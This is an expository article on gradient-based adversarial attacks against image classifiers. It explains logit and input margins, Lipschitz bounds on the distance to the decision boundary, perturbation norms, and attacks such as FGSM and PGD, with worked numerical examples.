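# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and the Lipschitz and margin properties of neural networks

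## Background on image classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a change too faint to see makes a network mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. A gradient-based attack finds such changes by using derivatives of the network's output to work out which way to change each pixel. The size of the change needed depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest and next-highest class scores, and on how fast that gap can shrink as the image changes. The network's Lipschitz constant bounds this rate.

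Adversarial examples matter in practice because deep networks now handle perception in autonomous vehicles and help radiologists read scans. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guaranteed limits on their sensitivity. They also note that "attack" is a term of convenience, since an adversarial example is the worst case of a noisy input and the mathematics is the same whether or not anyone intends harm.

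### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one intensity per pixel for a greyscale image and three, for red, green and blue, for a colour image. Researchers usually rescale these numbers from 0 to 255 to between 0 and 1. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a vector $x$ of 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers also often use MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

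A neural network is a function that takes this vector and returns one score per class. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build it up from single neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many neurons side by side form a layer, and a deep network feeds the output of each layer into the next. A training algorithm adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers on labelled examples are bad.

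The scores that leave the last layer, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for $K$ classes, are the logits. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 5.2, 3.1 and −0.4. The softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 0.89, 0.11 and 0.003. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class doesn't change.

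The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, here 5.2 − 3.1 = 2.1. For a predicted class $i$ and one competitor $j$, the margin function $f_i(x) - f_j(x)$ gives the difference between their logits as a function of the input $x$. It is positive where $i$ has the higher logit and zero where the two logits are equal. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal, so an arbitrarily small step can change the predicted class.

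How far an image lies from that boundary is a separate quantity, the input margin. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define it as the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that alters the prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$d_{in}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

Other papers call the input margin the minimum distortion or the robust radius. Computing the logit margin takes one run of the network, but computing the input margin exactly is intractable for deep networks in general. The distance from the original image to any altered image that changes the prediction is an upper bound on the input margin.

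Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger but changes no decisions, so every input margin stays the same. A large logit margin is therefore weak evidence of a large input margin unless we also know how steeply the logits change with the input.

### The gradient with respect to the input

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input, $\nabla_x f_k(x)$, records that steepness at one image. It has one entry per pixel value, so 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. An entry of 2 means that raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. For a small perturbation the effects simply add up:

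$$f_k(x+\delta) \approx f_k(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Subtracting the competitor's gradient from the winner's gives the gradient of the margin function. A small step against it shrinks the lead.

One could measure these entries by nudging each of the 3,072 values in turn and running the network again each time. Backpropagation gets them all in one backward sweep. The network first computes its output layer by layer. The algorithm then starts at the score and works back towards the pixels, multiplying by the derivative of each layer as it goes, which is the chain rule of calculus. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, write the result out for a small network with one hidden layer and a single output $g$ between 0 and 1:

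$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k)\, v_{ki}$$

Here $v_{ki}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden neuron $k$, $a_k$ is that neuron's output, and $w_k$ is the weight from the neuron to the final output. The factors $a_k(1-a_k)$ and $g(1-g)$ are the slopes of the S-shaped activation functions at the hidden neuron and the final output.

The gradient can also be misleading. If $g$ is 0.999, the factor $g(1-g)$ in the formula is about 0.001, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes wherever the boundary is. Biggio and colleagues' neural networks at first looked much harder to fool than support vector machines, an older type of classifier, because the attack stalled on flat stretches of $g$ after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards known samples of the other class, the attack succeeded far more often. Later work uses the term gradient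 masking for cases where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

Training uses the same backward sweep to compute the gradient with respect to the weights rather than the image. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) contrast training, which changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, with an attack, which changes one image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. For a single weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$, the gradient with respect to the weights is the image $x$, and the gradient with respect to the image is the weight vector $w$.

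### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. For $p \geq 1$ the $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is Euclidean length. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the largest absolute change, written $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_0$ "norm" counts how many values changed. It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count the same, but researchers treat it alongside the others. Attacks that keep $\ell_0$ small alter a few values, often by a lot, while attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ limit tend to alter nearly every value a little.

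*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses the perturbation sizes that have become standard. On CIFAR-10 it allows 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ (eight steps on the 256-step intensity scale) or 0.5 in $\ell_2$. On ImageNet it allows 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Conventions for $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are less settled. For $\ell_0$, *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) reports how often an attack succeeds under several limits on the number of changed values, along with the median number it changes. For $\ell_1$, Biggio and colleagues set an early limit of 5,000 intensity steps on the total change to an MNIST digit, or about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale.

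| Norm | What it measures | Example of a size in use | Adding 8/255 to all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | number of changed values | no single standard size | 3,072 |
| $\ell_1$ | sum of absolute changes | 19.6 (MNIST) | 96.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length | 0.5 (CIFAR-10) | 1.74 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest single change | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 |

A robustness figure can't be interpreted without its norm. The last column measures the same perturbation in four ways. The perturbation is just within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but its $\ell_2$ size is more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. Conversely, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 could change a single value by half its range, which would exceed the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

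Networks without any defence can often be fooled by changes much smaller than these limits. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step out of 255. They also concede that no norm measures human perception perfectly. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small $\ell_p$ changes as necessary but not sufficient, because a classifier that withstands them may still fail on a rotated or recoloured picture.

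Each norm on perturbations comes with a partner for measuring gradients, the dual norm. The simplest case is a linear score $w \cdot x$. Mądry and colleagues ask how far an attacker can raise it by changing each input by at most $\epsilon$. The best choice is to move every input by the full $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the score then rises by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. So an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the perturbation calls for the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. In general, for $p \geq 1$,

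$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight. Biggio and colleagues saw this in practice when their attack on a linear classifier kept raising the same feature until it reached its maximum value, then moved to the next.

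The dual norm also shows why a designed perturbation changes the score much more than random noise of the same size. For a linear score with 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, a perturbation of 8/255 per value raises the score by 0.96 if every sign matches that of its weight. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017. For a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of $w$, but only as far as the linear approximation holds.

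### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Croce and colleagues call a perturbation adversarial if it is within the allowed set and makes the predicted class differ from the correct one. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced the attack of that name, uses "adversarial perturbation" only for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, whether or not that class was correct. For an image that the network classifies correctly, both definitions place the nearest adversarial example at the same distance. If the network already misclassifies the image, the first definition requires no change, but under the second the image still has a positive input margin.

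An attack may also be targeted, meaning it is designed to produce one particular wrong label, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success. In both cases, the altered pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

An attacker with white-box access has the network's architecture and weights and can run backpropagation through it, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A black-box attacker can partly make up for this by training a substitute network, attacking it, and using the resulting inputs against the original. Biggio and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, training substitutes on only 100 samples labelled by the target detector. They evaded the real detector only slightly less often than with full knowledge of it. Most robustness researchers still assume white-box access because they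 want to measure the worst case.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack implementations, sort gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack takes a size $\epsilon$ as given and tries to make the network's error as large as possible within it. A minimum-norm attack has no set size and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\text{fixed budget:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \text{minimum norm:}\quad \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \;\;\text{such that}\;\; \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq y$$

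Here $y$ is the correct label. The first kind of attack either succeeds or fails at one perturbation size. The second returns a distance, which is an upper bound on the input margin when the image is correctly classified.

### Robust accuracy

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. It is hard to compute because the definition covers every such perturbation. A successful attack proves that an image should not be counted, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

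The network that led the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 in 2021 classified 92.23% of the unaltered test images correctly. AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, reduced its accuracy to 66.58% at perturbation size 8/255, and an additional attack reduced it to 66.56%. Its true robust accuracy at that size is therefore at most 66.56%. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. This bound, the certified robust accuracy, is the share of images that are both classified correctly and certified at that radius.

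Robust accuracy at a single perturbation size doesn't show how a model performs at other sizes, so researchers also plot robust accuracy against perturbation size. This robustness curve starts at ordinary accuracy, where the size is zero, and falls as the size increases. Cinà and colleagues compare attacks by the area under this curve, and note that an attack that succeeds at one size may not keep working at larger ones. If an attack still fails when very large perturbations are allowed, it probably has a bug or is getting gradients it cannot use.

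### Origins

The two forms of attack date from the first papers on the subject. Biggio and colleagues came from computer security, where malware writers want to evade filters. They framed evasion as minimizing an input's "malicious" score within a maximum distance of the original malicious sample, which is a fixed-budget attack. They preferred this to stopping just across the boundary because a defender can undo a bare crossing by shifting the decision threshold slightly. In the PDF experiments, the attack could only add keywords to a file, since removing content might break it. An attacker who knew all the weights of a linear detector could almost always evade it with five to ten additions.

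In a 2014 paper, Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". As Carlini and Wagner describe it, their method searches for the image closest to the original in $\ell_2$ distance that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class, so it is a minimum-norm attack.

Szegedy and colleagues also offered a first explanation, which Brau and colleagues recount. A network is a chain of layers, and each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, called its Lipschitz constant. Multiplying these constants gives a bound for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues found these bounds to be very large, which allows two nearly identical images to receive very different scores but does not prove that they will. The product assumes that every layer stretches the same difference by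 its maximum, and Brau and colleagues say the resulting estimate is typically far too pessimistic.

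## How margin and Lipschitz constant limit the distance to the decision boundary

The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the logit margin can shrink as the input changes, so no adversarial example exists within a distance equal to the margin divided by this constant. For a linear classifier, this quotient equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For a deep network, it is only a lower bound on that distance, and often far below it.

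### Linear classifiers

Suppose each class has a linear score, $f_j(x) = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, and the classifier predicts class $c$. The margin function against a competitor $j$ is

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x) = (w_c - w_j)\cdot x + b_c - b_j$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes $g_j$ by $(w_c - w_j)\cdot\delta$. By the dual-norm formula, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower $g_j$ by at most $\epsilon\|w_c - w_j\|_q$, and the best choice of direction lowers it by exactly that much. Bringing $g_j$ down to zero therefore takes a perturbation of size $g_j(x)/\|w_c - w_j\|_q$. An untargeted attacker can pick whichever competitor is easiest to reach, so the input margin is

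$$d_{in}(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}$$

The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. With the logits 5.2, 3.1 and −0.4 from before, the top class leads the other two by 2.1 and 5.6. If the corresponding weight differences have norms 3 and 10, the distances to the boundaries are 2.1/3 = 0.7 and 5.6/10 = 0.56, so the boundary with the third-place class is closer.

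The distance also depends on the norm. If a weight difference has 3,072 entries of size 0.01, its $\ell_1$ norm is 30.7 and its $\ell_2$ norm is 0.55. A lead of 2.1 then corresponds to a distance of 3.8 in $\ell_2$ but only 0.068 in $\ell_\infty$. Petersen and Zech use the linear case to show how having many inputs makes adversarial examples easier to find. If a weight vector has Euclidean length 1 and points in a random direction, its $\ell_1$ norm very probably grows with the number of inputs, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary becomes small compared with the length of the image vector.

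### The general bound

In a deep network the slope of $g_j$ varies from place to place, so the slope at the image doesn't settle how far away the boundary is. A limit on the slope still gives a minimum distance. The cross-Lipschitz constant $L_j$ is the smallest number for which

$$|g_j(x) - g_j(y)| \leq L_j\,\|x - y\|_p \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. With global constants, it reads

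$$d_{in}(x) \geq \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}$$

A short proof comes from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Put $y = x + \delta$ in the Lipschitz inequality and rearrange it:

$$g_j(x+\delta) \geq g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|_p$$

If $\|\delta\|_p$ is smaller than $g_j(x)/L_j$, the right-hand side is positive, so class $c$ still has a higher score than class $j$. If $\|\delta\|_p$ is smaller than this ratio for every competitor, class $c$ still has the highest score and the prediction stays the same, which completes the proof. A targeted attack fails whenever $\|\delta\|_p$ is smaller than the ratio for the target class, regardless of the ratios for the other classes.

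In one dimension, the graph of $g_j$ must stay between the two straight lines through $(x, g_j(x))$ with slopes $L_j$ and $-L_j$. Moving away from $x$ in either direction, the graph can't reach zero before the falling line does, at distance $g_j(x)/L_j$.

For a differentiable function, $L_j$ is the largest value of $\|\nabla g_j\|_q$ anywhere. This follows from adding up the changes in $g_j$ along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Over each short stretch, $g_j$ changes by at most the dual norm of the gradient times the length of the stretch, so the total change is at most the largest gradient norm times $\|\delta\|_p$.

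Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires differentiable scores, but a ReLU network's scores have kinks where a neuron switches on or off. Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to these networks. A straight line crosses only finitely many kinks, so the argument works on each stretch between kinks, and the score changes over the stretches add up to the total change.

The bound is useful only if the Lipschitz constant is finite. Brau and colleagues point out that feed-forward networks made of standard layers always have a finite constant, but the attention layers in transformers do not when the input can be arbitrarily large. To use the bound with transformers, one has to restrict the inputs to a bounded region.

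### Using only the slope near the image

Limiting the region also helps with ordinary networks. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Its global constant would reflect only the transitions, however far they are from the image in question. They therefore use the largest gradient norm within a ball of radius $R$ around the image, and their full theorem is

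$$d_{in}(x) \geq \max_{R > 0}\; \min\left\{ \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{\max_{\|y - x\|_p \leq R} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q},\; R \right\}$$

The guarantee can't exceed $R$, because the gradients outside the ball might be larger. Increasing $R$ raises this cap but may also increase the local Lipschitz constant by including steeper regions. Hein and Andriushchenko find the best radius by binary search. They note that for images, the maximum only needs to cover the part of the ball where all pixel values are between 0 and 1.

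For networks with one hidden layer, the local bounds on the Lipschitz constant were up to eight times smaller than the bounds derived from global constants, so the guaranteed distances were up to eight times larger.

### One constant for the whole score vector

Sometimes one has a single Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole vector of scores rather than one for each margin function. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, prove the corresponding bound for every $p \geq 1$. If $m(x)$ is the logit margin, and $L$ uses the $\ell_p$ norm for both inputs and outputs, then

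$$d_{in}(x) \geq \frac{m(x)}{2^{1 - 1/p}\,L}$$

The extra factor is $\sqrt{2}$ for $\ell_2$, 2 for $\ell_\infty$ and 1 for $\ell_1$. It arises because a margin function is the difference of two scores, and both can change at once. In the proof, this difference is the inner product of the score vector and a vector with 1 for class $c$, −1 for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The dual norm of that second vector is $2^{1/q} = 2^{1-1/p}$.

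*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) derives the $\sqrt{2}$ geometrically, by finding the nearest score vector in which another class ties with the winner. This vector moves the two highest scores to their midpoint and leaves the rest unchanged. With logits of 5.2 and 3.1, both move by 1.05 and meet at 4.15. The Euclidean length of this change is $\sqrt{1.05^2 + 1.05^2} \approx 1.48$, which is the margin of 2.1 divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest change in any score, so here it is 1.05, half the margin.

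The whole-vector bound is never better than the one from separate cross-Lipschitz constants, and it can be much worse. For example, if all logits rise by the same amount when an image gets brighter, no margin changes, but the Lipschitz constant of the score vector must still be large enough to account for that rise.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the $\sqrt{2}$ version and also give an intermediate one. If the last layer is linear with weight vectors $w_i$, and the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant $L_{sub}$, then $L_j$ is at most $L_{sub}\|w_c - w_j\|_2$. This bound accounts for the particular pair of classes only in the last layer, where doing so takes almost no computation.

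### Combining the bound with an attack

The inequality also works in reverse. Suppose an attack finds a perturbation of size $r$ that makes class $j$ tie with class $c$ or overtake it. The margin function $g_j$ has then fallen from $g_j(x)$ to zero or below within a distance $r$, so

$$L_j \geq \frac{g_j(x)}{r} \geq \frac{m(x)}{r}$$

A successful attack of size 0.1 on an image with a margin of 5 proves that the cross-Lipschitz constant for the two classes involved is at least 50. The same bound holds for the local constant in the ball of radius 0.1 around the image, because the margin falls to zero within that ball.

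Together, an attack and a Lipschitz bound bracket the input margin. With $L$ now standing for the largest $L_j$,

$$\frac{m(x)}{L} \leq d_{in}(x) \leq r$$

A better attack can lower the upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant can raise the lower bound, but a failed attack changes neither.

In practice, the lower and upper bounds on the distance can be very far apart. Avant and Morgansen computed both for an image and an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network. The global Lipschitz constant gave a lower bound of 0.00039 on the $\ell_2$ distance, and their local Lipschitz bound raised this to 0.0042. The smaller of two perturbations they found with simple gradient attacks had size 2.6. The true distance could therefore be anywhere from 0.0042 to 2.6, a range that spans a factor of about 600.

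Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to find out where such gaps come from. They split the gap into three parts:

$$\frac{m}{L_{computed}} \;\leq\; \frac{m}{L_{global}} \;\leq\; \frac{m}{L_{local}} \;\leq\; d_{in}$$

For a network trained without regularization, they estimated that each quantity was larger than the one before it, by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. They could get only rough figures, because they used the largest gradients they could find in place of the true constants, and the result of an attack in place of the true distance. Nearly all of the gap came from the difficulty of computing the constant, which they did layer by layer. By this estimate, the theorem would have underestimated the distance by less than a factor of two if given the right local constant.

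A wide bracket can also fail to show which of two models is more robust. Hein and Andriushchenko trained two kernel classifiers on MNIST, one with a standard penalty and one with a penalty on the gradients of the margin functions. The average attack needed an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.91 against the standard model and 3.12 against the other, which suggests that the gradient penalty helped. But the average guaranteed distance was larger for the standard model, at 0.058 compared with 0.045. They attribute the low guarantees to a loose bound on the gradients of kernel models. The attack sizes are probably the better guide here, but the brackets overlap almost entirely, so they don't prove which model is more robust.

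### The first-order estimate

A much cheaper number is the margin divided by the gradient norm at the image itself:

$$\hat{d}(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q}$$

This is the formula for a linear classifier, applied as if the slope at $x$ stayed the same all the way to the boundary. It resembles the Lipschitz bound but uses the gradient at one point instead of the largest gradient over a region, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the input margin. Avant and Morgansen remark that derivatives at a single point generally give no meaningful guarantee, and Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that relying on the size of the gradient at the input gives a false sense of security.

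A small example shows the difference. Take a classifier with two classes and two inputs, and let its margin function be

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 2 - x_1 - 3\max(0,\, x_1 - 1)$$

At the origin, the margin is 2 and the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, with norm 1, so the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is 2. But the function has fallen only to 1 at $x_1 = 1$, where its slope steepens from −1 to −4, so it reaches zero at $x_1 = 1.25$. The true distance is 1.25, which makes the first-order estimate 60% too large. Because the function depends only on $x_1$, these numbers are the same in every $\ell_p$ norm.

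The steepest slope anywhere is 4, so the cross-Lipschitz constant guarantees a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. Any ball around the origin with a radius above 1 contains part of the steep region, so its local constant is also 4 and its guarantee is at most 0.5. A ball of radius exactly 1 guarantees a distance of 1, because the slope inside it is 1 and the resulting ratio of 2/1 = 2 is capped at the ball's radius.

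A second margin function has the slopes in the opposite order:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = 2 - 4x_1 + 3\max(0,\, x_1 - 0.25)$$

The function starts with a slope of −4, which flattens to −1 at $x_1 = 0.25$. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.5, which is far too small, because the function is still 0.75 at $x_1 = 0.5$ and doesn't reach zero until $x_1 = 1.25$.

| At the origin | $g$ (steepens) | $h$ (flattens) |
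|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient norm | 1 | 4 |
| First-order estimate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cross-Lipschitz constant | 4 | 4 |
| Distance guaranteed by that constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best guarantee from a local constant | 1 | 0.5 |
| True distance | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The gradient norm at the image can't exceed the Lipschitz constant, so the first-order estimate is never smaller than the guarantee from the global constant. The estimate can be larger or smaller than the true distance. It is most misleading where the network's output is nearly flat close to the boundary, as in the saturated networks that stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack. The gradient there is close to zero, which makes the estimate very large.

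A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. The first-order estimate is exact when an image's distance to the edge of its region is greater than the estimate. Petersen and Zech prove that, in this case, a step slightly longer than the estimate, straight down the gradient, changes the prediction. No step shorter than the estimate can do so, because the function is linear the whole way. The condition fails for $g$ because the region ends at distance 1 and the estimate is 2.

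Petersen and Zech also state the local theorem using the largest average slope between the image and any other point in the ball, $|g(y) - g(x)| / \|y - x\|$, instead of the steepest gradient in the ball. This is enough because the proof only compares the altered image with the original. For $g$ and a ball of radius 1.25, the largest average slope is 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the guaranteed distance is 2/1.6 = 1.25, which equals the true distance. For $h$ the change doesn't help, because the steep part begins at the image itself and the largest average slope is still 4.

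### Comparing margins between networks

Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the logit margins, the gradients and therefore the Lipschitz constants ten times larger, but it does not move the decision boundary or change the ratio of margin to constant. Similarly, dividing the logits by 1,000 cuts the Lipschitz constants by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the boundary where it was. Neither a large margin nor a small Lipschitz constant alone therefore shows that a network is robust.

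Dividing all the logits by ten changes the softmax probabilities but doesn't move the decision boundary. With logits of 5.2, 3.1 and −0.4, the highest probability falls from 0.89 to 0.42. So softmax confidence can't be used to compare distances to the boundary across networks either.

Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, with a 1-Lipschitz network, whose design keeps the Lipschitz constant of its score vector at 1 or less, on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet had a logit margin of 10.2, but when they moved the image in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, the margin fell to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

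By the reverse inequality, the ResNet's cross-Lipschitz constant near this image is at least 10.2/0.07, or roughly 145. The other network's certified radius implies a logit margin of about $0.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.34$. This is 30 times smaller than the ResNet's logit margin, yet the other network keeps its prediction over a distance more than three times larger. The comparison is conclusive for this image because 0.07 is an upper bound on the ResNet's input margin and 0.24 is a lower bound on the other network's, but one image is weak evidence of how the two networks compare on average. Brau and colleagues also warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins gives guarantees that are correct but close to zero.

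A common objection to keeping the Lipschitz constant small is that it may restrict what a network can learn. Petersen and Zech partly answer this with an existence theorem for two classes. Let $D$ be the smallest distance between two training images with different labels. They show that some ReLU network classifies every training image correctly and has no adversarial example within $D/2$ of any of them. No classifier could guarantee a larger distance for both images in the closest pair, since its decision boundary must pass between them. The theorem shows that a small constant is compatible with fitting the training data, but the network's layers grow wider in proportion to the number of training images. It does not establish whether ordinary training would find such a network or how well the network would do on new images.

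### When the bound is exact

The Lipschitz bound equals the true distance when the margin function falls at its maximum rate along an entire straight line to the boundary. A linear classifier has this property everywhere. A deep network with a curved boundary can also have it if its score equals the distance to that boundary.

Brau and colleagues consider the two-class case, where the sign of a single score $F = f_1 - f_2$ decides the prediction. If $F$ is 1-Lipschitz, then $|F(x)|$ is at most the $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the boundary. It is smaller than that distance if $F$ changes more slowly between $x$ and the boundary than the Lipschitz bound allows. The distance function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Conversely, if $F$ is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, then near the boundary $F$ equals the distance, positive on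 one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues call models designed this way signed-distance classifiers. For these models, the guaranteed distance $|F(x)|$ equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

The functions $g$ and $h$ show how much the Lipschitz bound and the first-order estimate depend on the choice of score. Both functions are positive when $x_1$ is below 1.25 and negative when it is above, so they make the same decision on every input. The signed-distance score for the boundary $x_1 = 1.25$ is $1.25 - x_1$. At the origin, its margin is 1.25 and its slope has magnitude 1, so the Lipschitz bound, the first-order estimate and the true distance are all 1.25.

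## How gradient-based attacks search for the smallest perturbation

A gradient-based attack uses gradients to choose a change to the image, runs the network on the changed image, and usually repeats these steps many times. Attacks differ mainly in how they set the size of the change. Fixed-budget attacks use a size chosen in advance, while minimum-norm attacks calculate it from the margin and the gradient or adjust it by trial and error.

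### One step against a linearized loss

The simplest attack treats the loss $J$ as linear around the image $x$, whose correct label is $y$:

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \nabla_x J(x,y)\cdot\delta$$

Only the last term depends on the perturbation. As with a linear score, the best move under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ changes every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, with the sign of its gradient entry:

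$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. With an $\ell_2$ limit, the same argument gives a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient itself.

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the margin functions $g_j = f_y - f_j$:

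$$\nabla_x J = -\sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla g_j$$

With two classes, FGSM steps against the sign of the margin function's gradient. The size of the margin affects only the length of the loss gradient, which the sign function discards. With more classes, the loss gradient gives more weight to wrong classes with higher probabilities, so the step mostly targets the most likely wrong class, even if another class has a closer decision boundary.

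For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel value by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. For a deep network, the step is optimal only if the loss stays close to linear over the whole distance $\epsilon$.

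### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a multi-step version of FGSM:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection clips the total change to each pixel value to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, then clips the value itself to $[0, 1]$. If a value has already risen by $0.9\epsilon$ and the next step adds $0.25\epsilon$, the projection cuts the total from $1.15\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

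PGD can stop at a point where no small step raises the loss, although the loss is higher elsewhere in the allowed set. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, but for each image the final losses were very similar. This led the researchers to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses. They acknowledged that much higher losses could exist at isolated points that gradients might not lead to from any of the starting points.

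A fixed step size can also make PGD cycle. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out that each step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop. This often happens when the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the limit. A step carries the point out, the projection brings it back, and the next step does the same from the other side. The paper's method stops a run when it revisits a point, which saves computation without changing the result.

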